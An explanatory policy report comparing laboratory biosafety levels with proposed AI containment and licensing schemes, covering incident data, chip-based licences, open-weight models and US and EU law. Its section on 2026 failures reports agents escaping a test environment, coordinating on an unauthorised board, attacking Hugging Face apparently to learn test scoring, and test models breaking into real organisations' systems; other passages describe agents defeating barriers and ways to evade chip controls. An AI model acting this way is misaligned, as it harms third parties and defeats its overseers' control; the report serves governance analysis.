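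The precautions a biological facility needs depend on the work it does as well as on the microbe. A hospital that tests a blood sample for a virus may need fewer precautions than a factory that grows the same virus in large tanks. People often confuse a laboratory's biosafety level with the microbe's risk group, a separate scale from 1 to 4 that describes only how dangerous the microbe is. In a draft of its laboratory manual, WHO calls it a misconception that one directly determines the other.

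Each biosafety level combines working practices, safety equipment and features of the building. A BSL-1 laboratory needs little more than handwashing and tidy habits. BSL-2 adds specific training, restricted entry and enclosed cabinets for work that creates spray. A BSL-3 laboratory is separate from other work areas, with two sets of doors, air that flows inwards, and filters on the air that leaves. At BSL-4, staff wear full pressure suits or work through sealed cabinets, and they decontaminate before leaving.

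Adding precautions does not always make a laboratory safer. *Biological Risk Assessment* warns that staff may get around safeguards they find unnecessary. When a laboratory doesn't know enough to judge the risk, though, the chapter advises it to consider extra safeguards until it has more data.

### Which parts are law

CDC describes its biosafety guide as advisory, though some people use it as a regulation. American laboratories' binding obligations come mainly from funding conditions and a law on especially dangerous pathogens.

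The funding conditions come from the NIH Guidelines, which cover research with recombinant DNA, DNA that scientists have joined outside a living cell. If an institution receives any NIH money for such research, all of its recombinant DNA research must follow the guidelines, including projects that someone else funds. Its biosafety committee must review every experiment that the guidelines do not exempt. A company that takes no NIH money can adopt the guidelines voluntarily, and many do.

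The law on dangerous pathogens covers a list of microbes and toxins called "select agents", including anthrax, smallpox and ricin. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer them must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs with the Department of Agriculture. Like pesticide "registration", this is in effect a licence, because officials can refuse, suspend or revoke it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) checks the records of everyone who will have access. Laboratories need permission for each transfer and must immediately report any theft, loss or release.

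At the end of 2024 the programme supervised 230 organisations and 8,902 approved people. That year it carried out 196 inspections and refused access to 18 people, but did not suspend or revoke any registrations (Federal Select Agent Program). This could mean that laboratories comply well or that officials prefer milder measures, such as the voluntary correction plans that two organisations were following.

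The strictest rules therefore depend on which microbe a laboratory holds, rather than on its biosafety level. Adopting four similar levels for AI, without a law like the one on select agents, would reproduce only the advisory part of the biosafety system.

### How often pathogens escape

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) draws on a search of journals and news reports. It lists 309 infections of people working or studying in laboratories, eight of them fatal, and 16 accidental escapes, including three each of anthrax, polio and the SARS virus. Procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69% of the infections, and needle injuries caused 7%.

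About 81% of the infections involved microbes in risk group 2, and only three infections involved risk group 4. Far more people handle the milder microbes, so these figures don't mean that BSL-4 laboratories are safer per hour of work. In the largest outbreak, *Salmonella* infected 109 people across 38 American states, mostly students in teaching laboratories and employees of clinical ones.

The true numbers are certainly higher. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the period to 2024 and counted 712 infections. Three more years probably can't explain such a large increase, so the total seems to depend heavily on how researchers search.

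Laboratories covered by the select-agent law must report releases, so their data are better. From 2004 to 2010 they reported 639 releases, 11 of which involved an infected worker, and nobody died or infected anyone else (*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*). In 2023 there were 215 reports and one sick worker (Federal Select Agent Program), and in 2024 there were 273 reports and no illness. A "release" includes any worker exposure and any microbe that gets past the first barrier, so these figures suggest that later barriers usually work.

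The programme also says that since 2003, select agents in regulated laboratories have killed no workers and made no members of the public ill. Blacksell and colleagues list two deaths from plague bacteria in American laboratories between 2000 and 2021, so the claim probably depends on which strains and laboratories the programme regulates.

One bad escape can do more harm than hundreds of small accidents. In Lanzhou, China, in 2019, expired disinfectant allowed *Brucella* bacteria to spread through the air to people nearby. By the end of November 2020, the local health commission had reported 10,528 cases (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, 2026). That is 34 times the number of laboratory infections that Blacksell and colleagues found worldwide in more than two decades. A regulator who judged containment by the typical accident would badly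 underestimate the possible damage.

Containment can fail because a barrier breaks or because nobody put one in place. In Britain in 2007, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a damaged wastewater pipe at a high-containment site and caused an outbreak among livestock. In 2014, boxes of vials from 1946 to 1964, some containing smallpox virus, were found in an unsecured storage room on an NIH campus. Better laboratory filters would not have helped, because the vials weren't in a containment laboratory.

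### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023, modelled loosely on biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little more practical help than a search engine. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later.

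Each of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) set precautions against theft of the model and misuse by customers. The company promised to pause development if it could not meet the precautions a new model required. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model needed that level's precautions.

Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The company still assesses its models for catastrophic risk, and now sets out its findings in risk reports and its plans in a safety roadmap. It also still measures models against thresholds, and in June it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the one for novel chemical or biological weapons. But it dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer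 pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic could make this change because the levels were its own policy. A university that receives NIH money must follow the NIH Guidelines even if a rival is publishing faster.

### Levels based on connections

The inventor Ric Richardson made a similar complaint ten days before the rewrite. Richardson (2026), in *The Safety People Are Walking Out*, called Anthropic's levels a good idea but objected that the company assessed itself. He proposed four levels with outside supervision:

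1. Assistants that run on a phone or laptop and cannot reach other systems would need only basic records.
2. Agents that use the internet, send emails or book flights would need identity checks and a log of their actions.
3. Agents that can move money, read medical records or manage supply chains would need independent monitoring and regular outside audits.
4. The most capable models, which might deceive people or copy themselves, would need continuous independent monitoring and national supervision.

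The first three levels depend on what the system is connected to, and the fourth depends on its capability. A frontier model on a disconnected computer could therefore belong in level 1 or level 4. Richardson doesn't say which, but a regulator could apply the higher one. The bicycle wholesaler's purchasing agent can move money, so it would be in level 3 and need outside audits, even if it never spent more than a few hundred euros.

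Richardson would monitor what goes into and out of an AI system without trying to understand what happens inside. He compares this with the airlock of a BSL-4 laboratory, which "doesn't need to understand the biology". He builds and writes about such monitoring systems, so he has a stake in the idea.

The comparison with an airlock is limited because an AI system is useful only if its answers get out. A laboratory can sterilise everything that leaves, since nothing alive is supposed to escape, but an AI monitor has to let most answers through and detect the harmful ones. A filter that can't tell a working weapon design from a chemistry lesson would have to block both or allow both. As with a broker's limits, monitoring at the boundary works much better for things software can measure.

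### Levels for data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting the data used to train biological AI models according to five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. Nearly all biological data would be BDL-0 and unrestricted. BDL-1 covers data from which a model could learn the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. BDL-2 and BDL-3 cover data on properties such as which species a virus can infect and how it spreads among people. BDL-4 covers data on changes that make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous than their natural forms.

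BDLs are connected to biosafety levels only by name. A laboratory's biosafety level does not indicate the level of its data, so BDL-3 data need not come from a BSL-3 laboratory.

There is some evidence that withholding training data reduces capability. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Other researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and its predictions improved. So leaving data out of one model isn't enough, because anyone who can get both the model and the data can restore the capability.

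For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend "trusted research environments". Approved researchers send their programs to isolated computers that hold the data, and only checked results come out. The parameters of any model trained there on high-hazard data would have to stay inside.

The proposal's main uncertainty is whether it restricts the right data. Some models predict how well a virus will spread from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels restrict. If that approach keeps improving, the levels would need revision. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing could save lives.

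### An illustration of four levels

None of these schemes lists permitted connections, staff, logging and inspection for each level, as a laboratory manual might. The following table illustrates how a regulator could do so, but nobody has proposed or tested it. It follows the biosafety principle that the hazard determines the barriers, so higher levels restrict connections more. In Richardson's first three levels, by contrast, having more connections puts a system in a higher level.

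| Level | Typical work | Permitted connections | Staff | Logging | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow or weak systems with little hazard | Any lawful connection | No special training | Ordinary business records | Only after a complaint |
| 2 | Well-tested general models doing routine work | Named sites, accounts and telephone numbers, with limits on spending and calls | A named person who can stop the system | Every outside action, kept for a year | Self-declaration, with random checks |
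| 3 | Models with some dangerous abilities, or work with sensitive data | An allow-list of sites, without logins | Vetted staff; two people must approve any new connection | Every request and command, stored where the system cannot alter it | By an outsider before work starts, then yearly |
| 4 | New frontier models not yet assessed, and tests of hacking or self-copying | None; a person checks each result before it leaves | Vetted specialists, with two on duty throughout | Everything, including failed attempts, with live alerts | By an outsider before each new type of test, plus unannounced visits |

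A regulator would assign a level to each piece of work, as laboratories do. The purchasing agent would be at level 2, and its named connections would be its forty suppliers, its broker and its price list. If the developer tested the same model's ability to break into computers, that test would be at level 4, because the developer would be encouraging the model to do something dangerous and might have switched off its usual safeguards.

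The hardest cases would be ordinary jobs that need a dangerous ability. A bank might want to check its live systems with a model that is excellent at finding software flaws, but level 3 would forbid this without a login. The bank could let the model examine a copy of its software offline, but the model would miss flaws that appear only in the live version.

### Assessing an unknown hazard

Microbiologists can look up decades of experience with a known bacterium, including reports of past infections, but a new AI model has no such record, and its developer may release another within months. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an essay published on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, argues that "the BSL-1 of AI does not yet exist" and that AI hazards cannot yet be graded like viruses, because nobody fully understands what the models can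 do.

The essay argues that AI developers should apply the strictest safety standards in the meantime, because laboratories automatically study unknown viruses at BSL-4. The claim about viruses overstates the American guidance, which only advises laboratories to consider extra safeguards while information is missing. Starting with the strictest standards is still sensible for a new frontier model, provided the developer can move the model down a level once tests show it is safe enough.

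Biology has the same problem with organisms that scientists have altered. Several researchers have unexpectedly made a microbe more virulent, so *Biological Risk Assessment* treats assessment as something to update as the research progresses. For AI, a regulator would want a new assessment after a system is trained further or given a powerful tool. But assessing an AI system means running it and encouraging it to show dangerous abilities, so the containment has to be ready before anyone knows how much is needed.

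### Containing a file

A laboratory can count its vials, lock the freezer and destroy what it no longer needs, but a model's parameters are a file that can be copied without removing the original. The owner may therefore not notice a copy being made, and deleting the original does not delete the copies.

New York State Assembly bill A3356 defines a high-risk system as "uncontained" if so many people have reproduced critical parts of its source code, in substantially their original form, that controlling its use is practically impossible. The bill would prohibit developers from deliberately or negligently letting this happen without the Secretary of State's written permission. Doing so negligently would normally be a misdemeanour. The Secretary could also use the bill's emergency suspension power if a system was at substantial risk of becoming uncontained.

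The definition rightly recognises that beyond some number of copies, no order can bring a system back. But it has three gaps. Like the bill's rules on changes to a system, it covers source code but not parameters. It counts reproduction by "individuals", so a system that copied itself onto ten thousand computers might not meet it. And a single copy held by a hostile government would not make a system uncontained, although the owner would have no more chance of getting it back. Suspending a licence could help before a leak, for example by forcing a careless developer to stop publishing new versions, but it has no effect on copies that have already leaked.

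Copying is physically limited by the speed of the connection. Suppose a model's parameters take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them out would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic from the computers holding them to ten megabits per second, it would take more than nine days. That would give staff much longer to notice the copying, though someone who could walk out with a hard drive would avoid the limit.

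### Containing something that acts

A virus can escape through a gap in containment, but an AI agent can also search for one by examining its surroundings, trying different approaches and learning from failures. This changes how much protection a barrier gives. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and 1,200 agents each make ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^12,000, or about 70%. The chance could be higher if the agents share what they learn.

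Biosafety levels rely on several barriers because one can fail by accident. If three barriers are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual chances of failing, which is usually tiny. But an AI agent that finds an administrator's password might switch off all three barriers around it. Barriers around an AI system therefore need to be different from one another and out of the system's control. A separate firewall that the agent has no account on gives more protection than three settings in the same program.

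### What failed in 2026

Containment failed in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

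So isolation failed both between the agents and the outside world and among the agents themselves. Detection was also slow. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The seventy thousand messages came to almost sixty per agent, a volume that an automatic alarm could have detected if someone had set one. OpenAI moved to contain the agents and later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

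Anthropic's case looks more like a barrier that was never properly set up. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, in some cases as far back as April. Anadolu Agency attributed the break-ins to misconfigured tests. Code from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic halted its external hacking tests and paused the riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

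The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. They occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 4% and 14%. An unsanctioned action is not necessarily an escape, because an agent can disobey its instructions without getting past any barrier. But at a rate of 8%, a developer that ran 1,000 similar tests a day would have about 80 to investigate.

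The two developers' failures call for different remedies. An inspector with a checklist could find a missing barrier before a test begins, for example by trying to reach an outside website from the test computer. That check takes minutes, and level 4 in the table would require it before each new type of test. The check might not reveal a weakness that only a persistent agent would find, so a developer also needs further barriers, live monitoring and a quick way to shut the test down.

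In these cases, two of the best-funded developers made serious mistakes within a few months of each other, after having their barriers checked only by their own staff or partners they had chosen. This doesn't show that containment is hopeless. Nobody can calculate how often barriers fail, because there is no public count of the tests that ended without trouble.

### Who inspects

Richardson contrasts AI companies with biology laboratories, where "the people doing the research don't get to decide on their own". This is true of research on select agents but less true of other research. The biosafety committees that review most American experiments belong to the institutions doing them. Garbuglia and colleagues report that 32 of the 34 African countries with a BSL-3 laboratory have no biosafety regulations or mandatory training. They recommend an independent international body to audit laboratories,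 which suggests that biology has not yet solved the problem of oversight.

Expert inspectors have accidents too. The CDC helps to run the select-agent programme, yet in 2014 its staff failed to kill anthrax bacteria properly. That same year, one of its influenza laboratories contaminated a mild strain with a deadly one and sent the mixture to another laboratory, which discovered the mistake.

Inspection would be practical for the highest AI containment levels, because few companies train frontier models. The select-agent programme carries out nearly one inspection a year for each organisation it supervises, but it could not do this for every firm with an AI purchasing agent, so level 2 in the table relies on self-declaration and random checks. Speed would be a bigger problem. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) aims to send inspection reports within 30 business days, and in 2025 it met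 this target for 88% of reports, despite a 43-day gap in government funding. A six-week wait is acceptable for a laboratory building that will stand for decades, but it would take up about a third of the time between releases for a developer that releases a new model every 120 days.

The duty to report releases may be the most useful part of the biological system to copy. Laboratories sent in 273 reports in 2024, and none of the releases caused illness, so officials could learn from small failures before anyone was hurt. AI developers could likewise report every unauthorised connection, including those that did no damage. This duty would depend on good logs, since a developer cannot report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI did not discover until a week after the Hugging Face attack ended that its own agents were probably behind it.

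## Can such licences be enforced, and would courts allow them?

Since developers may not notice what their own systems are doing, a regulator would also need help from the companies that supply AI systems with computers, telephone lines, brokerage accounts and other resources. These companies can refuse to serve an unlicensed system, but only if they can recognise one.

### Who could refuse an unlicensed system

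| Who could refuse | What it can see | What it usually can't see | If someone runs an open-weight model privately or abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a rented model | Requests and answers | Everything the operator has connected to the model | Has no contact with the copy |
| Cloud host | The customer, the number of chips and the outgoing connections | The purpose of the work | Has no role unless the operator rents its computers |
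| Chip with a built-in licence | The amount of computation and the chips it is connected to | The purpose of the work | Works only if the chip has the feature and nobody has disabled it |
| Telephone carrier | The customer and the number of calls | Whether the caller is a machine | Still works, but less well for calls from abroad |
| Broker | The customer and the size of each order | Whether a program chose the trade | Still works |
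| Website | The account and what it does | Whether a person or an agent is using the browser | Still works on its own pages |

A cloud host can learn something about a customer's work without reading the customer's data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a host could recognise large training runs from the number of chips, how steadily they work and how they exchange data. A customer could disguise a run by adding pointless calculations or splitting the work among several hosts. An agent that has already been trained and runs on a few chips would be much harder to spot, and these measurements would not show whether it was making legitimate purchases or committing fraud.

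The wholesaler's purchasing agent would be easy to stop. It runs on a rented model and relies on a carrier, a broker and forty suppliers' websites, and any of the companies providing these services could block some or all of its work. A regulator would have much more trouble stopping an operator that owns its computers and does not intend to apply for a licence.

### Licences built into chips

One way to reach that operator is to make the chips themselves require a licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design that works as follows:

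1. The manufacturer gives each chip a permanent identity number. It also stores the licensing authority's public key, which the chip can use to check the authority's signature, in memory that nobody can alter.
2. The operator asks for a licence. The authority issues a small file that names the chip, carries a serial number and allows a set amount of computation, and signs the file with a secret key.
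3. The chip checks the file. It rejects a forged licence, a licence for another chip, or an old licence that the operator is trying to use again.
4. A meter on the chip counts the work it does, for example in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's operations.
5. When the chip has used up its allowance, it stops or slows down until the operator loads a new licence.

If a chip performs 10^15 operations per second and each licence allows 10^21, the licence would last a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The authority could then shut the chip down by refusing to renew the licence, without finding the chip or sending it a command. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes small allowances so that a regulator could switch off a model in this way.

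If the authority suspended an operator just after a renewal, the chips could run on their remaining allowance for another eleven days, or twice as long at half speed, because the meter counts work rather than time. Hourly licences would be much quicker to enforce, but 100,000 chips would need 2.4 million renewals a day, and if the authority's computers failed, every lawful operator would have to stop within about an hour.

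Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, so the basic method works commercially, but Intel's customers have relatively little to gain from breaking the lock. Chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, whereas the user of a licensed AI chip may be the attacker and can take the chip apart. O'Gara and colleagues list tampering with the meter, bypassing the slowdown and cutting the power among the possible attacks. They describe research on licences for AI chips as "nascent".

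A chip licence also applies to everything the chip runs, whether permitted or forbidden. If an operator's agent broke its telephone licence, a regulator could refuse to renew the operator's chip licences, but that would stop everything else the operator ran on those chips. If the operator rented the chips, the cloud host could close the operator's account with much less disruption. Chip licences would therefore be most useful where no host is willing to cooperate.

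### Lists of permitted chips

A chip can also have an allow-list of the other chips it may exchange data with, which limits how many chips can work together on one model.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles a group of chips that can communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. In the other version, each chip checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect, and refuses further connections once it reaches a cap. Only a trusted authority can change the cap, which it could raise to let a licensed developer build a larger group. A fixed set is simpler, but it makes failed chips harder to replace, and chips fail fairly often in large data centres.

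An operator could get around either limit by tampering with a few chips and using them as a bridge between groups. Methods of training one model across distant computers with less communication would also weaken the limits.

These lists are much better suited to controlling training than controlling agents. If a finished model's parameters take up one terabyte and each chip holds 100 gigabytes, ten chips can store the model, though running it would need some more memory. A cap of 1,000 chips might prevent someone from training a frontier model but would not prevent them from running one. A cap low enough to prevent both would stop many ordinary businesses from using AI.

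Both controls also take time to spread, because many chips already in use lack them. *How to not build AGI* argues that the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version, and O'Gara and colleagues think software updates might be enough for some controls. But an operator trying to avoid the rules could refuse the update. Aguirre's chapter acknowledges that as chips get faster, a fixed limit on computing power would apply to ever smaller groups of them, and eventually to single chips.

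### An open-weight model run abroad

Suppose a fraudster downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a dozen older chips in a country with no AI licences. He removes its safeguards and uses it to telephone Americans, place trades and run fake shops.

Most of the rules in the earlier sections would not affect someone who runs a published model on his own hardware. The developer cannot withdraw his copy, no cloud host can close his account, and his chips have no licence that could expire. He controls the outbox on which a one-day hold on outputs depends, so he could bypass the hold. Any waiting period before release ended when the developer published the parameters, and a containment level would be too late for the same reason.

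The carrier and the broker could still stop him, because their limits on calls and orders apply whether a person or a frontier model places them. He could try to avoid the limits by paying other people to open accounts in their own names, or by using a foreign carrier or a cryptocurrency exchange that doesn't check its customers' identities. But a better model would not make the limits themselves less effective.

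A restriction on a closed model becomes less useful once someone publishes an open-weight model with the same abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, but the *Economist*'s 2026 view of China's best models, many of which are open-weight, also suggests a gap of only months.

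If open-weight models are still three months behind closed ones, a 30-day wait before a closed model's release would end well before an open-weight model caught up. A one-year suspension would keep the model's abilities from the public for only about three months. For the other nine months, it would mostly penalise the suspended developer's customers. The three-month gap is an average for general ability, so the gap in a particular skill, such as hacking, could be much longer or shorter.

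A regulator could lengthen the gap by also restricting the release of open-weight models, but other countries would have to do the same. Unless they did, restricting models would give defenders a few months to prepare, while restricting telephone lines or brokerage accounts can remain useful as long as carriers and brokers enforce the rules.

### What counts as speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and an AI company could use it to challenge a licence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how such a challenge might go. They want the government to restrict dangerous models, so they have some reason to find the obstacles manageable. Their analysis treats three parts of an AI system differently:

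- **Algorithms.** The First Amendment probably protects the programs that engineers write to train and run a model, because people read them and use them to discuss ideas.
- **Parameters.** It probably does not protect a model's parameters, which lawyers usually call weights. They are a huge collection of numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody reads them to learn what another person thinks.
- **Outputs.** It probably protects text that a person produces with a model, as it protects other writing. It probably does not give the model any right to speak for itself.

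The first two conclusions rely heavily on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who needed an export licence to publish his encryption program. The courts sided with him on source code, which people write and read. But the appeals court did not extend its reasoning to object code, which only machines use, and Mark and Scher think that parameters are more like object code. *Bernstein* is not binding on other courts, and when Mark and Scher wrote, the Supreme Court had not ruled on whether software or the output of a language model is speech.

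Their conclusion about outputs draws on *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision on political spending by corporations. The Supreme Court protected corporations' speech partly because corporations are associations of people, which a language model is not. But people also have a right to hear speech, which the court has applied even to foreign propaganda. An author who publishes an essay written with AI could therefore rely on both her own rights and her readers'.

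Licensing what an AI system may do avoids part of this dispute. Requiring a licence for an agent to hold a brokerage account does not stop anyone from publishing an algorithm or a file of parameters. A rule against releasing open-weight models would restrict that kind of publication and so raise the dispute directly.

### Permission before speaking

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds.

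A classic prior restraint forbids a particular publication. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused to allow it. The test usually taken from that case is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

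An administrative prior restraint requires people to get permission first, as a licence does. Courts can accept one if it has four safeguards:

1. The official must apply clear standards.
2. The official must decide promptly.
3. The applicant must be able to go to court.
4. The government must justify a refusal, rather than leaving the applicant to prove that she deserves permission.

If a court decided that New York's A3356 licensed speech, the bill's vague character test for applicants and slow reviews of rewritten systems would count against it.

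Courts also apply a stricter test to rules based on the content of speech. A ban on AI-written articles about vaccines would be content-based, so a court would apply strict scrutiny. The government would have to show a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary. A limit on the number of automated calls to each person would be content-neutral, because it would apply whatever the caller said. The government would then need only to show an important interest and a rule that is substantially related to it and leaves people other ways to communicate. Courts have accepted highway safety and saving energy as important interests, and preventing serious harm from AI should easily qualify.

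### Connecting, trading and publishing

The rules in this report cover activities that range from conduct to speech. Trading is closest to pure conduct, because an order to buy euros creates a contract, even if it also expresses an opinion. The closest precedent is *CFTC v. Vartuli*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2000. The defendants sold software that gave customers signals to buy and sell currency futures, and the court let the CFTC require them to register. It did not treat the software as protected speech in that setting, because customers were supposed to follow the signals mechanically. The purchasing agent places its hedge without any person acting on a signal, so a court would probably be even more willing to let its trades be regulated.

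A rule about connecting is less clear-cut. Although a call consists of talk, a limit of five calls a day to one number restricts conduct, because it applies whatever the agent says. A rule that only "truthful" agents could use the telephone would be very different, because an official would have to judge whether their statements were true.

A rule about publishing outputs is closest to speech, so the one-day delay would be the hardest of these rules to defend. Its chances would depend on the version:

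| Version of the delay | What a court would probably ask | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on trades and payments only | Whether the rule is a reasonable regulation of business | Good |
| Timer on every output, with no official reading it | Whether a day is longer than necessary, and whether people can communicate in other ways | Uncertain |
| Official reads outputs and can block them | Whether the scheme has the four safeguards | Poor for ordinary messages |
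| Hold only on messages about listed topics | Whether the rule passes strict scrutiny | Poor, except for topics such as weapons |

The one-day rule might be easier to defend in court because the purchasing manager can still send her agent's email from her own account, which gives her another way to say the same thing. Closing that loophole would make the delay more effective but also make it look much more like a ban on speech. Even with the loophole, a newspaper that used AI to translate breaking news could reasonably argue that a day's wait made the translation worthless.

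Holding only the riskiest outputs is more useful than a uniform delay, but it can be harder to defend in court if "risky" depends on a message's content, such as whether it discusses viruses or criticises a company. A regulator could avoid most of this problem by defining risk in other ways, such as by the value of an order or the number of people who will receive a message. But that rule would miss some harm, because it would let through a dangerous message sent to one person.

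### The argument that everything is speech

A company challenging such a licence would argue that the distinction between speech and conduct doesn't work for language models, because almost everything they do is produce text, including web searches, emails and orders to a broker. The company would say that a government controlling which text may reach the outside world is controlling speech, whatever it calls the rule.

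Mark and Scher take this objection seriously, accepting that a language model's speech is difficult to separate from its conduct and that safety tests could change what a model is willing to say. In one experiment they cite, training models to write insecure code made some of them malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. Other research has found that safety training can strengthen a model's political bias. A licence that required safety training could therefore change a model's political speech, even if its terms did not mention politics.

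They reply that the tests are meant to prevent dangerous conduct. They call it censorship when a Chinese model refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, but they think a model's refusal to explain how to make a biological weapon is closer to a limit on conduct. This comparison is persuasive about motive, but it is less persuasive as a legal argument because they also say that instructions for such a weapon would still be speech. Their better argument is that restrictions on those instructions could pass strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful negotiation, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

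The objection could also apply to an internet licence. In 2017 the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, because it cut them off from so much lawful speech. A company could argue that requiring a licence before an agent can read the web similarly restricts the agent's user. The government's best answer is that the user can still open the pages herself. This is a good answer today for the wholesaler's manager, but it would be weaker for someone who relies on an agent because of a disability, and it may become weaker for everyone as agents take over more reading and writing.

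The free-speech objection could well defeat a licence for reading public websites, and it would seriously threaten a licence for political calls, where the Club for Growth has already made such an argument. It is unlikely to defeat limits on trades, because courts have long let governments regulate contracts even though contracts are made with words.

### Which agency could issue the licences?

An agency also needs legal power to issue licences, and two recent Supreme Court decisions have made that power harder to establish. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret unclear laws themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. Judges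 may still find an agency's reading persuasive, especially if the agency reasoned carefully and has been consistent.

Mark and Scher conclude that no federal agency has the power to license AI models in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards but cannot enforce them. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for part of his 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. The Act is mainly meant to secure supplies for national defence, so it would be a weak basis for restricting who may release or use a model.

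The Commerce Department's export controls on Fable 5 show that officials can sometimes act without a new law. But the controls at first applied only to non-Americans, so they are weak evidence that the department could require American firms to have a licence.

Agencies that already regulate a particular activity are in a better position. Congress gave the FCC power over artificial voices on the telephone, and the SEC and CFTC power over brokers. Extending a broker's duty to set limits would be a much smaller step than inventing a licence to use the internet. The FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" four months before *Loper Bright*, so a judge could now reach a different conclusion, though the FCC's reading fits the word's ordinary meaning well.

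Slow rulemaking would be another problem. A major federal rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in a second review. That is 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments, and a developer that releases a model every 120 days would have released two more by then. If the agency wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies, it may also need separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say that approval can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268.

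Congress could shorten or waive these procedures, and agencies can skip public comment for "good cause". A court accepted that reason for a 2003 rule that let officials quickly revoke the certificates of pilots who posed a security risk. But courts interpret the exception narrowly, so an agency that used it for every update would take a considerable legal risk. Congress could reduce that risk by setting the main duties in law and letting the agency update only the technical tests.

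These limits on federal agencies do not apply to the states. New York could pass A3356 without waiting for Congress, although the law would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has some of the powers that American lawmakers are still debating. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

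A developer does not need the European Commission's approval to put a model on the market, but the Commission can take the model off the market afterwards, much as an authority revokes a licence. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning they could do harm on a very large scale. Their developers must test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the model's parameters. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the Act excuses some open-source models from part of the paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. The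 Commission could therefore order the developer of a dangerous open-weight model to stop distributing it, but the order would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

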